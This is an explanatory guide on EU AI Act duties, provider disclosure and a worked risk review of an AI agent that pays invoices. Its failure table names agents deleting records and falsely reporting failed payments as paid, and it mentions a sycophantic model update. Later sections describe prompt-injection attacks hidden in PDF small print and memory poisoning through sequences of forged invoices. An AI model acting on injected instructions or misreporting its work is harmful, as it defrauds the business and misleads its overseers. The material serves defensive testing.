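The 14-day deadline binds only companies that signed the transparency chapter. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta signed nothing. Companies that did not sign must still obey Article 53, but they have to show the Commission another adequate way of doing so. Mistral's customers therefore have a deadline that Meta's customers lack, even though Mistral got a lower grade than Meta in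 the Future of Life Institute's index. A builder can use both the signature and the grade, since they cover different things.

### What the Commission can enforce

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from providers, test their models itself, and order them to fix a breach or withdraw a model. It can fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15% of it.

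Builders can complain formally to the European Commission through its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). On the form, a builder explains why it qualifies to complain, what happened and which rule it believes the provider broke. The complaint can't be anonymous, but the Commission promises to handle it confidentially. It gives no deadline for a decision. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a complaint does not itself establish a breach, but a well-supported one can give the AI Office grounds to open an inquiry.

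The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq dates them to August 29, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives August 24. According to Mondaq, the Office used one set to ask about security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Neither set, as Mondaq describes them, concerned documentation for builders.

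A shop is unlikely to get quick help from regulators. The European Commission calls informal dialogue with providers its "first tool of choice". Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that regulators should concentrate on the few providers of the most capable models. That is sensible for catastrophic risks, but it makes a dispute over one shop's unanswered letter a low priority.

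### When the builder has duties of its own

Most of the Act's heavier duties concern AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or score people's credit. The shop's refund agent isn't high-risk, but the shop still has to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. If the shop also lets the agent decide who may pay in instalments, it has probably built a credit-scoring system, which is high-risk.

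The law firm CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), which Microsoft promoted, gives an example from recruitment. A recruiter who uses Microsoft's Copilot to translate or summarise CVs, and then judges the candidates personally, is only a user of an AI system. If the recruiter's team builds an agent that scores and ranks the candidates, the company may become the provider of a high-risk system.

That company must manage the system's risks, control the quality of its data, write technical documentation, arrange human oversight and make the system accurate and secure. For most uses on the list, it can do the required conformity check itself. Whoever then uses the system, often the same company, must monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and stop using it if it seems to endanger people.

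The security duty in Article 15 includes protecting against inputs that attackers design to make a model fail, which fairly describes prompt injection. So the builder must make its system resist such attacks, but Annex XII doesn't require the model's provider to share any results from testing the model against them.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments published on July 24, 2026, narrows this gap a little. Article 53 stayed the same, but under Article 25, when another company turns a supplier's AI system into a high-risk one, the supplier must now provide technical documentation, explain "known limitations and failure modes", and give that company targeted access for testing. Bristows' *The Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that these duties are new. The shop wants similar help for its refund agent but can't claim it, because the agent isn't high-risk.

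Even companies building high-risk systems may find these rights hard to claim. The supplier owes nothing if it has clearly stated that its system is not to become a high-risk one, and any company could add that sentence to its standard terms. The rule applies to finished AI systems such as Copilot. A company that builds directly on a model depends instead on another paragraph of the article, which requires it and the model's provider to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help it needs. That paragraph also covers open-weight general-purpose models, but someone who has only downloaded the files may struggle to find anyone willing to sign such an agreement.

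None of this applies yet, because the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, for stand-alone uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028, for AI inside regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Until then, a large builder can write the three duties from Article 25 into its contract with the provider.

A builder can also become the provider of a *model* by modifying one, in which case its documentation duties cover only the modification. Guidelines the Commission published in 2025 suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. Fine-tuning on the shop's old emails would fall far below that threshold. Training once on 3,000 emails of 500 tokens (short pieces of text) each takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ calculations for a model with 700 billion parameters,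 using the common estimate of six calculations per parameter per token. If the original training took 10²⁵ calculations, the threshold would be about half a million times higher.

### Three other approaches

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers to publish information about their models. It covers developers of models whose training used more than 10²⁶ calculations. When they release a new model, they must publish a report on its intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They can redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why. A builder can read all this without being a customer, and the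 state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. But the act counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage, so the shop's fraudulent $400 refunds would fall far below the threshold.

The US government uses its purchasing power to get documentation about models. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies' spending, issued memorandum M-26-04 on buying large language models. It carries out an executive order by President Trump that requires the government's models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must obtain the seller's acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users and a way to report outputs that break the two principles. They can also request more, including evaluation results, when a use calls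 for it. Unlike Annex XII, the memorandum makes a card a condition of sale, but it mainly covers bias and accuracy, so a card that satisfies a federal buyer may contain no test of prompt injection. A small company lacks the government's bargaining power, but it can ask whether the provider has already prepared these documents for federal customers.

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, that expected banks to check the models they bought as well as those they built. Banks were to obtain the vendor's evidence on how it developed the model, test results showing that the model worked as expected, and a statement of its limitations. They were also to validate their own use of the model, document any customisation, monitor the results and plan for the vendor's withdrawal. If a vendor kept its methods secret, the bank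 was to rely more on testing outcomes. In April 2026, US regulators replaced SR 11-7 with guidance that excludes generative and agentic AI, so their model-risk guidance no longer offers a ready-made rule for a bank's refund agent. The 2011 list is still a good guide for checking one, because it calls for both the vendor's test results and the buyer's own testing.

### Whether builders should get more

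The main argument for wider disclosure is that builders are responsible for their agents, but the evidence is in the provider's hands. The law already makes providers of the most capable models produce evaluation results, so sending builders a summary would take far less work than having thousands of them run the same tests. Article 78 already provides for confidentiality. While the Code was still a draft, the *Code of Practice Position Paper* from the appliedAI Institute, a German organisation that works on AI adoption, objected that builders could not see a model's architecture, data management practices or energy use. The final form gives them the architecture, so this kind of pressure can work.

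Providers have a serious security objection, which is that a fraudster can register a company, call it a builder and request the same documents as an honest business. An attacker who knew that a model failed mostly when emails contained a fake control panel would try that first. The danger depends on how much detail the documents contain. The text of successful attacks is directly useful to a criminal, while a success rate with the number of attempts and the type of agent reveals much less. Anthropic already publishes such rates, including for Fable 5.1's weaker settings.

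Training methods and the workings of a classifier can be valuable trade secrets, but a rival would gain very little from knowing the model version, the test date and whether safeguards were on. A builder needs all three to know whether a figure applies to the model it is using.

Cost is a better argument against answering customers individually than against disclosure itself. If 100,000 customers each sent a question that took half an hour to answer, a provider would need about 28 people working full-time for a year. Giving them all one standard sheet would avoid most of that work. The burden would be heavier for small providers, especially if the law made them run new tests. Having to share only existing results would be easier, though it could tempt a company to run fewer tests or word the results vaguely.

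A published number can also mislead, as Fable 5.1's first coding score would have without a breakdown by which model answered. This is a reason to require test conditions along with results. The Model Documentation Form could reasonably include an entry for each safety test relevant to agents, giving the exact model and safeguards, the kind of task, the number of attempts, the success rate and the date. Providers could share the attack texts only with the authorities.

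## A worked review: an agent that pays invoices

Suppose a catering wholesaler with 60 employees wants an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The wholesaler and its figures are made up, but it asks for the kinds of evidence that real providers and testers produce.

The wholesaler receives about 400 invoices a month by email, mostly as PDF attachments. A clerk opens each one, finds the matching purchase order, checks the amount and enters the payment on the bank's website. At nine minutes an invoice, this takes 60 hours a month. The finance manager wants an agent to do all of it unattended for invoices up to $30,000. The wholesaler would build the agent on a closed public model, accessed through the provider's API, and give the agent tools to search orders and supplier records, make payments and send email.

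This agent is easier to attack than the shop's refund agent in one respect. Bank details look odd in a complaint about a kettle, but every invoice is a request for money with an account number on it. A fraudster can send a forged invoice with no hidden text, and the agent has to notice that the account is wrong.

### How the agent could fail

| Failure | How it could happen here | Published evidence that bears on it |
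|---|---|---|
| Injected instruction | Small print in a PDF tells the agent to use a new account | Prompt injection tests on agents that call tools |
| Wrong payment | The agent pays an invoice twice, or reads $1,250.00 as $12,500 | Very little |
| Leaked data | A "supplier" asks for its account statement and receives a competitor's prices | Tests in which attackers try to extract data from an agent |
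| Destructive action | The agent deletes supplier records that it takes for duplicates | Tests of destructive actions and overstepped permissions |
| False report of success | The bank rejects a payment and the agent marks the invoice as paid | Tests of honesty about finished work |

Published tests help least with wrong payments, because matching an invoice to the right order depends on the wholesaler's own records.

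Version 1.5 of IMDA's framework, from May 2026, groups the harm agents do into erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, biased or unfair actions, data breaches and disruption to connected systems. The table covers all of these except bias, which could arise here if the agent paid large suppliers promptly and let small ones wait. False reports by the agent have their own row because the wholesaler will use the agent's records to look for the other failures.

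IMDA also recommends taint tracing, which means mapping every path that untrusted data can take through the system. The obvious paths here are the email's subject, body and attachment, but the notes field in the supplier record is easier to overlook. If the agent copies a sentence from an email into the notes, it will read that sentence next month as part of the wholesaler's own data. An attack could therefore succeed a month after the email arrived, and a test that sends one email at a time would miss it.

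### What to ask the provider for

The wholesaler can collect some of the evidence without contacting anyone.

| Leading providers already publish | Reason to collect it |
|---|---|
| The exact model name, version and release date | A result for another version may not apply |
| Injection results by type of agent, with the number of attempts | Outsiders write nearly everything this agent reads |
| Which safeguards were on in each test, and which model answered | The wholesaler gets only the safeguards that run on its own account |
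| Results on destructive actions, overstepped permissions and false reports | These failures need no attacker |
| Usage policy and service terms | They settle who bears a loss and what testing the provider allows |
| Retirement dates for models | Each retirement forces a new round of tests |
| Corrections to earlier results | A withdrawn figure may have justified one of the agent's permissions |

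Many providers publish only part of this, but a customer can reasonably ask for the rest. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, written by the nonprofit coalition Partnership on AI for companies that release models, lists disclosure of test methods, criteria, results, limitations and gaps as a minimum practice. This applies even to makers of narrow models such as music generators.

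The wholesaler has to ask for other items, and may have to sign a confidentiality agreement to get them.

| Available on request or in confidence | Reason to ask |
|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II report | An auditor has tested how the provider protects customers' data |
| Other certificates, with their scope | A certificate may not cover the service that the wholesaler uses |
| How long the provider stores emails, who can read them and whether it trains on them | Invoices contain prices and bank details |
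| Notice of security incidents and of faults in published tests, with a trace of the results affected | The provider will usually know first |
| The classifiers on this account, and what happens to a blocked request | A fallback model may be easier to fool |
| Injection results for tool use, if the system card lacks them | This is the closest match to the agent's job |
| Notice before the provider changes the model or its safeguards | The wholesaler needs time to test again |

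Anthropic offers its SOC 2 Type II report through its Trust & Compliance Center. Partnership on AI recommends that providers notify partners of significant incidents, but it lists this as a step beyond the minimum, so the wholesaler should try to get it into the contract. A wholesaler in the EU can also request the documentation in Annex XII. A wholesaler that reaches the model through a cloud company should send that company the same questions. If the model is open-weight, it should also compare the cloud company's copy with a trusted one.

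A narrow question is harder to answer with marketing. The wholesaler could write: "In tests where this model version read emails and called tools, how many injection attempts did you make, how many succeeded, which safeguards were on, and when did you run the tests?" A provider that has run such tests can answer in four lines. A reply that its models undergo rigorous red teaming gives none of these facts, so the wholesaler should treat it as no answer.

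Some requests are unreasonable, and each has a better substitute:

- **Training data.** The provider may have no right to pass on licensed or personal text, and nobody could tell from it whether the agent will pay a forged invoice. A summary of the types and sources of data is enough.
- **All raw transcripts.** Transcripts can contain working attacks and other customers' information. There are also too many of them. A person who read one a minute would need about 4,000 working years for the 481 million that Anthropic scanned after the summer's incidents. The method, the counts and a few redacted failures are more useful.
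- **A guarantee of behavior.** A model can treat the same invoice differently on two occasions, and no finite test rules out a rare failure. The provider can promise things it controls, such as notice periods and data handling.

Providers' terms put the risk of an agent's mistakes on the customer. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users of OpenAI's own agentic features responsible for supervising those features and for the actions and transactions the features carry out on their behalf. An earlier version of Anthropic's commercial terms left customers to judge whether the model's outputs suited their purpose and where a person should review them. OpenAI also supplies beta services "as-is", without warranties, so the wholesaler shouldn't let a preview model make payments.

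### What the certificates attest

A SOC 2 report is an independent accounting firm's opinion on a company's controls over its systems and its customers' data, using criteria from the American Institute of CPAs. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company chooses whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type I report assesses the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report also assesses whether the controls worked over a period of months.

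For the wholesaler, this is evidence that, for example, the provider limits which of its employees can read supplier invoices, but not that the model will ignore an instruction hidden in one. Even "processing integrity" concerns whether the provider's service handles requests completely and accurately, and the service can do that while the model misreads an amount. The exceptions that the auditor found deserve attention, as do the controls that the report assumes customers operate themselves, such as protecting their API keys.

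ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. A certification body checks that the organisation has policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and reviews its own performance. AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* includes a table that matches the standard's controls to process checks in Singapore's AI Verify testing framework, and the table gives a fair idea of what an auditor looks at. The standard sets no maximum attack success rate, so two certified providers can have models that differ greatly in how often they follow instructions in a malicious email.

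AIUC-1 is more relevant to the wholesaler's worry because it applies to agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. Certification combines a review of the applicant's policies with technical tests of the agent, repeated at least quarterly. An insurer has a reason to test properly because it pays for failures, but if it also sells certificates, it has a reason to keep its customers passing.

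An AIUC-1 certificate for a ready-made invoice agent would be useful evidence about that product as its vendor configures it, but not about an agent the wholesaler builds itself on the same model. Either way, the wholesaler should ask for the test report behind the certificate and look for the number of injection attempts.

Singapore has begun accrediting outside firms that test AI. AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) describes the AI Tester Accreditation Programme, announced by a minister on May 18, which is meant to recognise competent firms. Accreditation could help the wholesaler choose a firm to attack its agent, but it doesn't certify the agents the firm tests.

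### Whether the wholesaler may attack the model

The wholesaler plans to send hundreds of forged invoices through the provider's servers, which could breach some providers' terms of service. Anthropic's usage policy forbids customers to bypass security controls without authorisation, but its section on hacking does not prohibit security testing, under certain conditions, on systems the customer owns or operates. A 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement barred customers from evading rate limits or bypassing "protective measures or safety mitigations". The terms tracker ConductAtlas quotes a clause in Anthropic's commercial terms that bans reverse engineering.

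Together, these terms seem to permit testing whether the wholesaler's own agent pays a forged invoice. They don't permit attempts to switch off the provider's classifiers or extract its hidden instructions. It's unclear whether they permit testing an invoice with an injected command, because a strict reader could call the model's trained resistance to such commands a safety mitigation. An email to the provider giving the dates, account, number of runs and type of attack should settle this, and the wholesaler should keep the reply.

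Even permitted tests can trigger automatic enforcement. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, Anthropic can warn, throttle, limit, suspend or terminate accounts that violate its policy. The wholesaler should therefore test from a separate account and ask whether a suspension there would also stop its real payments. A specialist firm might need adjusted safeguards to develop attacks, and people doing authorised security work can apply for these through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. The wholesaler's final test should use the ordinary safeguards, because its agent will run with them.

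The bank and the accounting software company have terms too. Many banks offer a test version of their payment interface, and the wholesaler should use it.

### The wholesaler's own tests

IMDA lists four things to test in an agent before launch, and each has a concrete version here.

1. **Task execution.** The wholesaler runs past invoices whose correct payments it knows and counts wrong amounts, suppliers and dates.
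2. **Compliance with policy.** It sends invoices just above and below the limit for approval, and pairs of invoices that together exceed it.
3. **Tool calls.** It checks that the agent looks up the order before it pays, and that every field in the payment request is right.
4. **Robustness.** It makes the bank's test interface time out after accepting a payment, to see whether the agent pays again.

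IMDA also advises testing the whole workflow in realistic conditions, with repeated runs. It suggests fixed rules for grading structured tool calls and AI or human graders for free text. A program can check each payment's account and amount against the correct answer, so only the agent's emails need an AI or human grader.

Published examples of such testing come from Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which pairs companies that build AI applications with specialist testers. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched it in July 2025, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), and by May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications.

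One of them, *Agents for Financial Accounting and Reporting*, is close to the wholesaler's plan. It describes a test of Earlybird, an accounting service whose agents read emailed invoices, write entries into the ledger and match them to bank transactions. The testing firm Knovel Engineering ran about 100 anonymised documents through a copy of the system. It blurred, tilted and compressed some of them to imitate bad scans, and planted malicious instructions in others.

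Knovel also tried to corrupt the system's memory. Earlybird's agents remember how they classified a transaction and skip the analysis when a similar one arrives, so a single forged document might affect how they classify later transactions. Isolated malicious documents did not affect later work, but the memory tests led Knovel to stress layered checks and human oversight. If the wholesaler's agent remembers suppliers, its tests should include sequences of invoices, such as a harmless one from a fake supplier on Monday and a large one on Thursday.

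The case study gives no failure rates, so a reader can copy the method but can't tell how safe Earlybird is. Even if all 100 documents had been attacks and none had succeeded, the true attack success rate could still have been 3%. The wholesaler's agent would send money, while Earlybird's agents write ledger entries, which an accountant can correct.

To test for data leaks, the wholesaler can adapt a test that Knovel ran on an internal chatbot at the property company City Developments Limited. IMDA reports that Knovel logged in to accounts with restricted access, asked increasingly indirect questions about forbidden subjects, and compared the answers with those that authorised users received. The wholesaler could write as one supplier and ask about another's prices, first directly and then through questions such as whether its own quote was "still the lowest".

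An agent may also disclose too much when nobody tries to trick it. In a sandbox that Google ran with Singapore government agencies, an agent filled in applications for social assistance and often included personal details that the form didn't need. Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore AI Agents Sandbox Reveals Efficiency Gains but Also Significant Risks* adds that the agent only occasionally asked a person first. The wholesaler should check a sample of the agent's routine emails to suppliers for information the suppliers don't need.

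A crash can look like a successful defense. *Job Matching with Personalised Insights*, which describes a test of a recruitment site's AI feature, warns that a timeout or system error can stop a harmful request by accident and shouldn't be counted as a security feature. If the agent fails to pay a forged invoice because the PDF reader broke, the wholesaler should exclude that run and repair the reader. It should also exclude runs in which the provider's classifier blocks an attack, unless it has confirmed that the classifier will also run in normal use.

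Such testing takes weeks. Knovel spent 25 days on Earlybird, which contributed three days of its own. The recruitment test took 40 days of the testers' time and four of the client's. At $800 a day, 25 days would cost the wholesaler $20,000, most of what the agent could save in its first year. The wholesaler could instead do a smaller test itself and give the agent less authority.

### How many clean runs are enough

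By the rule of three, 300 clean, independent runs let the wholesaler say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. An agent with a 1% rate would pass all 300 only 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the wholesaler needs about 3,000 clean runs.

The finance manager cares more about the chance of a fraud in a given year. If the wholesaler receives ten malicious emails a month, it receives 120 a year. At a 1% attack success rate per email, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70%.

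| Clean attack runs | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of at least one fraud in a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 97% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 70% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 11% |

The true failure rate may be far lower than the one in the second column, but the test alone can't show that. An agent with a 0.1% failure rate would pass 300 runs without a failure 74% of the time, and one with a 1% rate would do so about 5% of the time. Both can produce a clean result, but the second would let through ten times as many frauds on average.

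Only relevant runs count. If the agent pays 300 ordinary invoices correctly, that is good evidence about its arithmetic but no evidence about how it handles forged ones. If the wholesaler writes 60 attacks and runs each five times, and the agent nearly always treats the same email the same way, the wholesaler learns little more than it would from 60 runs, and the limit is about 5%. It is better to write 300 different attacks that vary the supplier, the wording, the amount and where the instruction is hidden.

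A single failure in 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6%. The wholesaler would then have to fix the cause and test again with new attacks, because a fix that blocks the old email may not block a reworded one. The limit also applies only to attacks like those in the test, and a fraudster who adapts will succeed more often.

### Payment limits, approval and the decision

The clerk's 60 hours a month cost the wholesaler $25,200 a year at $35 an hour. The next table compares that saving with the expected loss to fraud under four designs. The figures are based on ten malicious emails a month, each requesting the largest payment the design allows, and on a person taking 90 seconds to approve each payment. In the design with a $500 limit, the clerk still handles the 160 invoices above that amount each month.

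| Design | Staff cost saved per year | Expected fraud loss at 1% success | Expected fraud loss at 0.1% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays up to $30,000 alone | $25,200 | $36,000 | $3,600 |
| A person approves every payment and stops nine frauds in ten | $21,000 | $3,600 | $360 |
| A person approves every payment and stops half the frauds | $21,000 | $18,000 | $1,800 |
| Agent pays up to $500 alone | $15,120 | $600 | $60 |

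If testing has produced only 300 clean runs, the finance manager's original plan could lose more than it saves. Careful approval reduces the expected loss as much as using a model ten times harder to fool would. With 3,000 clean runs, unattended payment saves about $1,000 a year more than approval on average. But it also carries an 11% chance each year of losing $30,000 or more, a risk that a firm of 60 people may reasonably refuse.

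The table also shows how much the expected loss depends on the approver. IMDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has usually been right. It suggests tracking how often approvers reject the agent's proposals and how quickly they respond, since very few rejections or very fast approvals may mean they aren't reading them. Planting bad payments, as with the shop's fake refunds, directly measures how many the approver catches. If the approver catches 18 of 20, the true catch rate could still be as low as about 70%, which would triple the expected loss in the table.

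Approvers do better with short requests that state the risk. "Pay $4,180 to Hartley Glass for order 2291; the sender's address is new" is easier to judge than a page of logs. If no approver is available, IMDA advises refusing the action by default, so the payment waits.

The wholesaler can remove the most profitable attack by building the payment tool so that it accepts only a supplier number, an order number and an amount, and looks up the bank account itself. The agent then cannot specify a new account, even if an email instructs it to. IMDA prefers such fixed limits to instructions in a prompt, which a model may ignore. Fraudsters would instead try to change the account on file, so the agent should have no tool for that. An employee would make each change after phoning the supplier on a number from the old record.

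One of IMDA's case studies goes further. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, runs a payroll agent that receives a new authorisation each month. The authorisation lists the employee records the agent can use and caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware holds the salaries and account numbers, checks each action against the authorisation and blocks anything outside it. The agent sees only reference codes, so it can't reveal account numbers. The wholesaler could set a weekly ceiling in ordinary software. If orders due this week total $48,000, a ceiling of $50,400 allows 5% for late changes and stops a run of bad payments from emptying the account.

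IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need a person's approval, though elsewhere it describes agents that need approval only above a set amount. Dayos, a company in another of its case studies, sorted requests to its IT department by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review them. Its agent handles about 60% alone, such as password resets. It needs an engineer's approval for 30%, and never touches the remaining 10%. The wholesaler's decision follows the same pattern:

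- The agent may pay invoices of $500 or less alone, if they match an open order and the account on file. These are 240 of the 400 invoices.
- A person approves the other 160, which takes about four hours a month.
- The agent can't add suppliers, change bank details or delete records.
- The bank's own log, and not the agent's report, determines whether the accounting system shows an invoice as paid.

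This design saves about $23,500 a year in staff time. A successful injection could still cause a duplicate or early payment to a real supplier, but the wholesaler can usually recover the money. Because forged accounts no longer work, 300 attack runs without a success are adequate evidence for the $500 permission, though they would not have been for the plan the finance manager first proposed.

IMDA recommends introducing agents gradually, so for the first month the agent only proposes payments while the clerk works as before. Comparing the two gives 400 runs on ordinary invoices. If none is wrong, the error rate is below about 0.75%. That could mean up to three wrong payments a month, so the wholesaler should keep checking a sample after launch.

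### When the model changes

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, without changing its name. Users complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. OpenAI later said that its standard tests and user trials had looked good. Some expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An invoice agent built on such a model might be more likely to believe a supplier who writes that the director has already approved the payment.

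OpenAI's API offered dated versions of GPT-4o, which stayed fixed, and a separate name that pointed to whichever version ChatGPT was using. Builders should choose a fixed version wherever the provider offers one and record its full name with their test results. The safeguards around a fixed version can still change, as Fable 5's classifiers did. Anthropic emails customers when it updates its commercial terms, usage policy and certain other legal documents, but a customer who relied on those emails could miss a change to a classifier.

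Providers also retire old versions. In 2025, Anthropic's documentation said it would give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. If a full retest takes 25 working days, as Knovel's work did, the wholesaler would have about three and a half weeks left to fix what it finds. It should ask its provider for the current notice period and start testing the replacement on the day the notice arrives.

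IMDA advises organisations to define in advance which events trigger a review.

| Type of trigger | Example at the wholesaler | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | A new model version, tool, host or classifier | Repeat all tests; a person approves every payment until the agent passes |
| Environmental | Invoices begin to arrive in Polish and in euros | Test ordinary and forged invoices of the new kind |
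| Performance | Approvers reject twice as many payments as usual, or the logs show a fallback model | Stop unattended payments and read the logs |
| Regulatory | New rules on checking a payee's name | Review the agent's permissions |

IMDA suggests a lighter review for minor changes, such as refinements to a prompt, and a full review for changes to the model or the agent's autonomy. That is sensible for meetings and paperwork, but less so for attack tests. Lee and colleagues couldn't tell which part of a harness had changed the attack success rate, so even a minor prompt edit might affect it. Once the wholesaler has its 300 attacks and a program to grade them, it can rerun the attacks after every edit to the prompt.

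A small daily test can catch changes that nobody announced. If the wholesaler sends the same 20 forged invoices through the test copy each morning, a change that raises the failure rate to 20% will show up the same day 99% of the time. A rise from 0.1% to 1% would show up on only about 18% of days, so the daily test can't replace the full one.

### A short version for a small firm

A plumbing firm with five employees and 30 invoices a month can't spend 25 days on testing, and it would save only four or five hours a month. It probably wouldn't build its own agent either, but would switch on a feature in its accounting software. It can do the following in about a day:

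1. Let the agent prepare payments, and have the owner release them in the bank's app. For 30 invoices this takes about 45 minutes a month.
2. Set a low daily transfer limit at the bank, where neither the agent nor the accounting software can change it.
3. Phone the supplier, on a number already on file, before accepting any change to its bank details.
4. Ask the software vendor which model the agent uses, whether anyone has tested the agent with malicious invoices, how many attempts they made and when. If the vendor can't say, keep the agent to reading and filing.
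5. Look up the model's prompt injection results in its system card or on a public ranking, and avoid a product whose model does badly.
6. Check that the vendor's terms allow it, then email the agent 30 fake invoices, some with a wrong account and some with instructions in small print. Even if it flags all 30, the true failure rate could be almost 10%, so this test can expose a bad product but can't justify removing the owner's approval.
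7. Send the 30 invoices again every three months, and whenever the vendor announces a new model.
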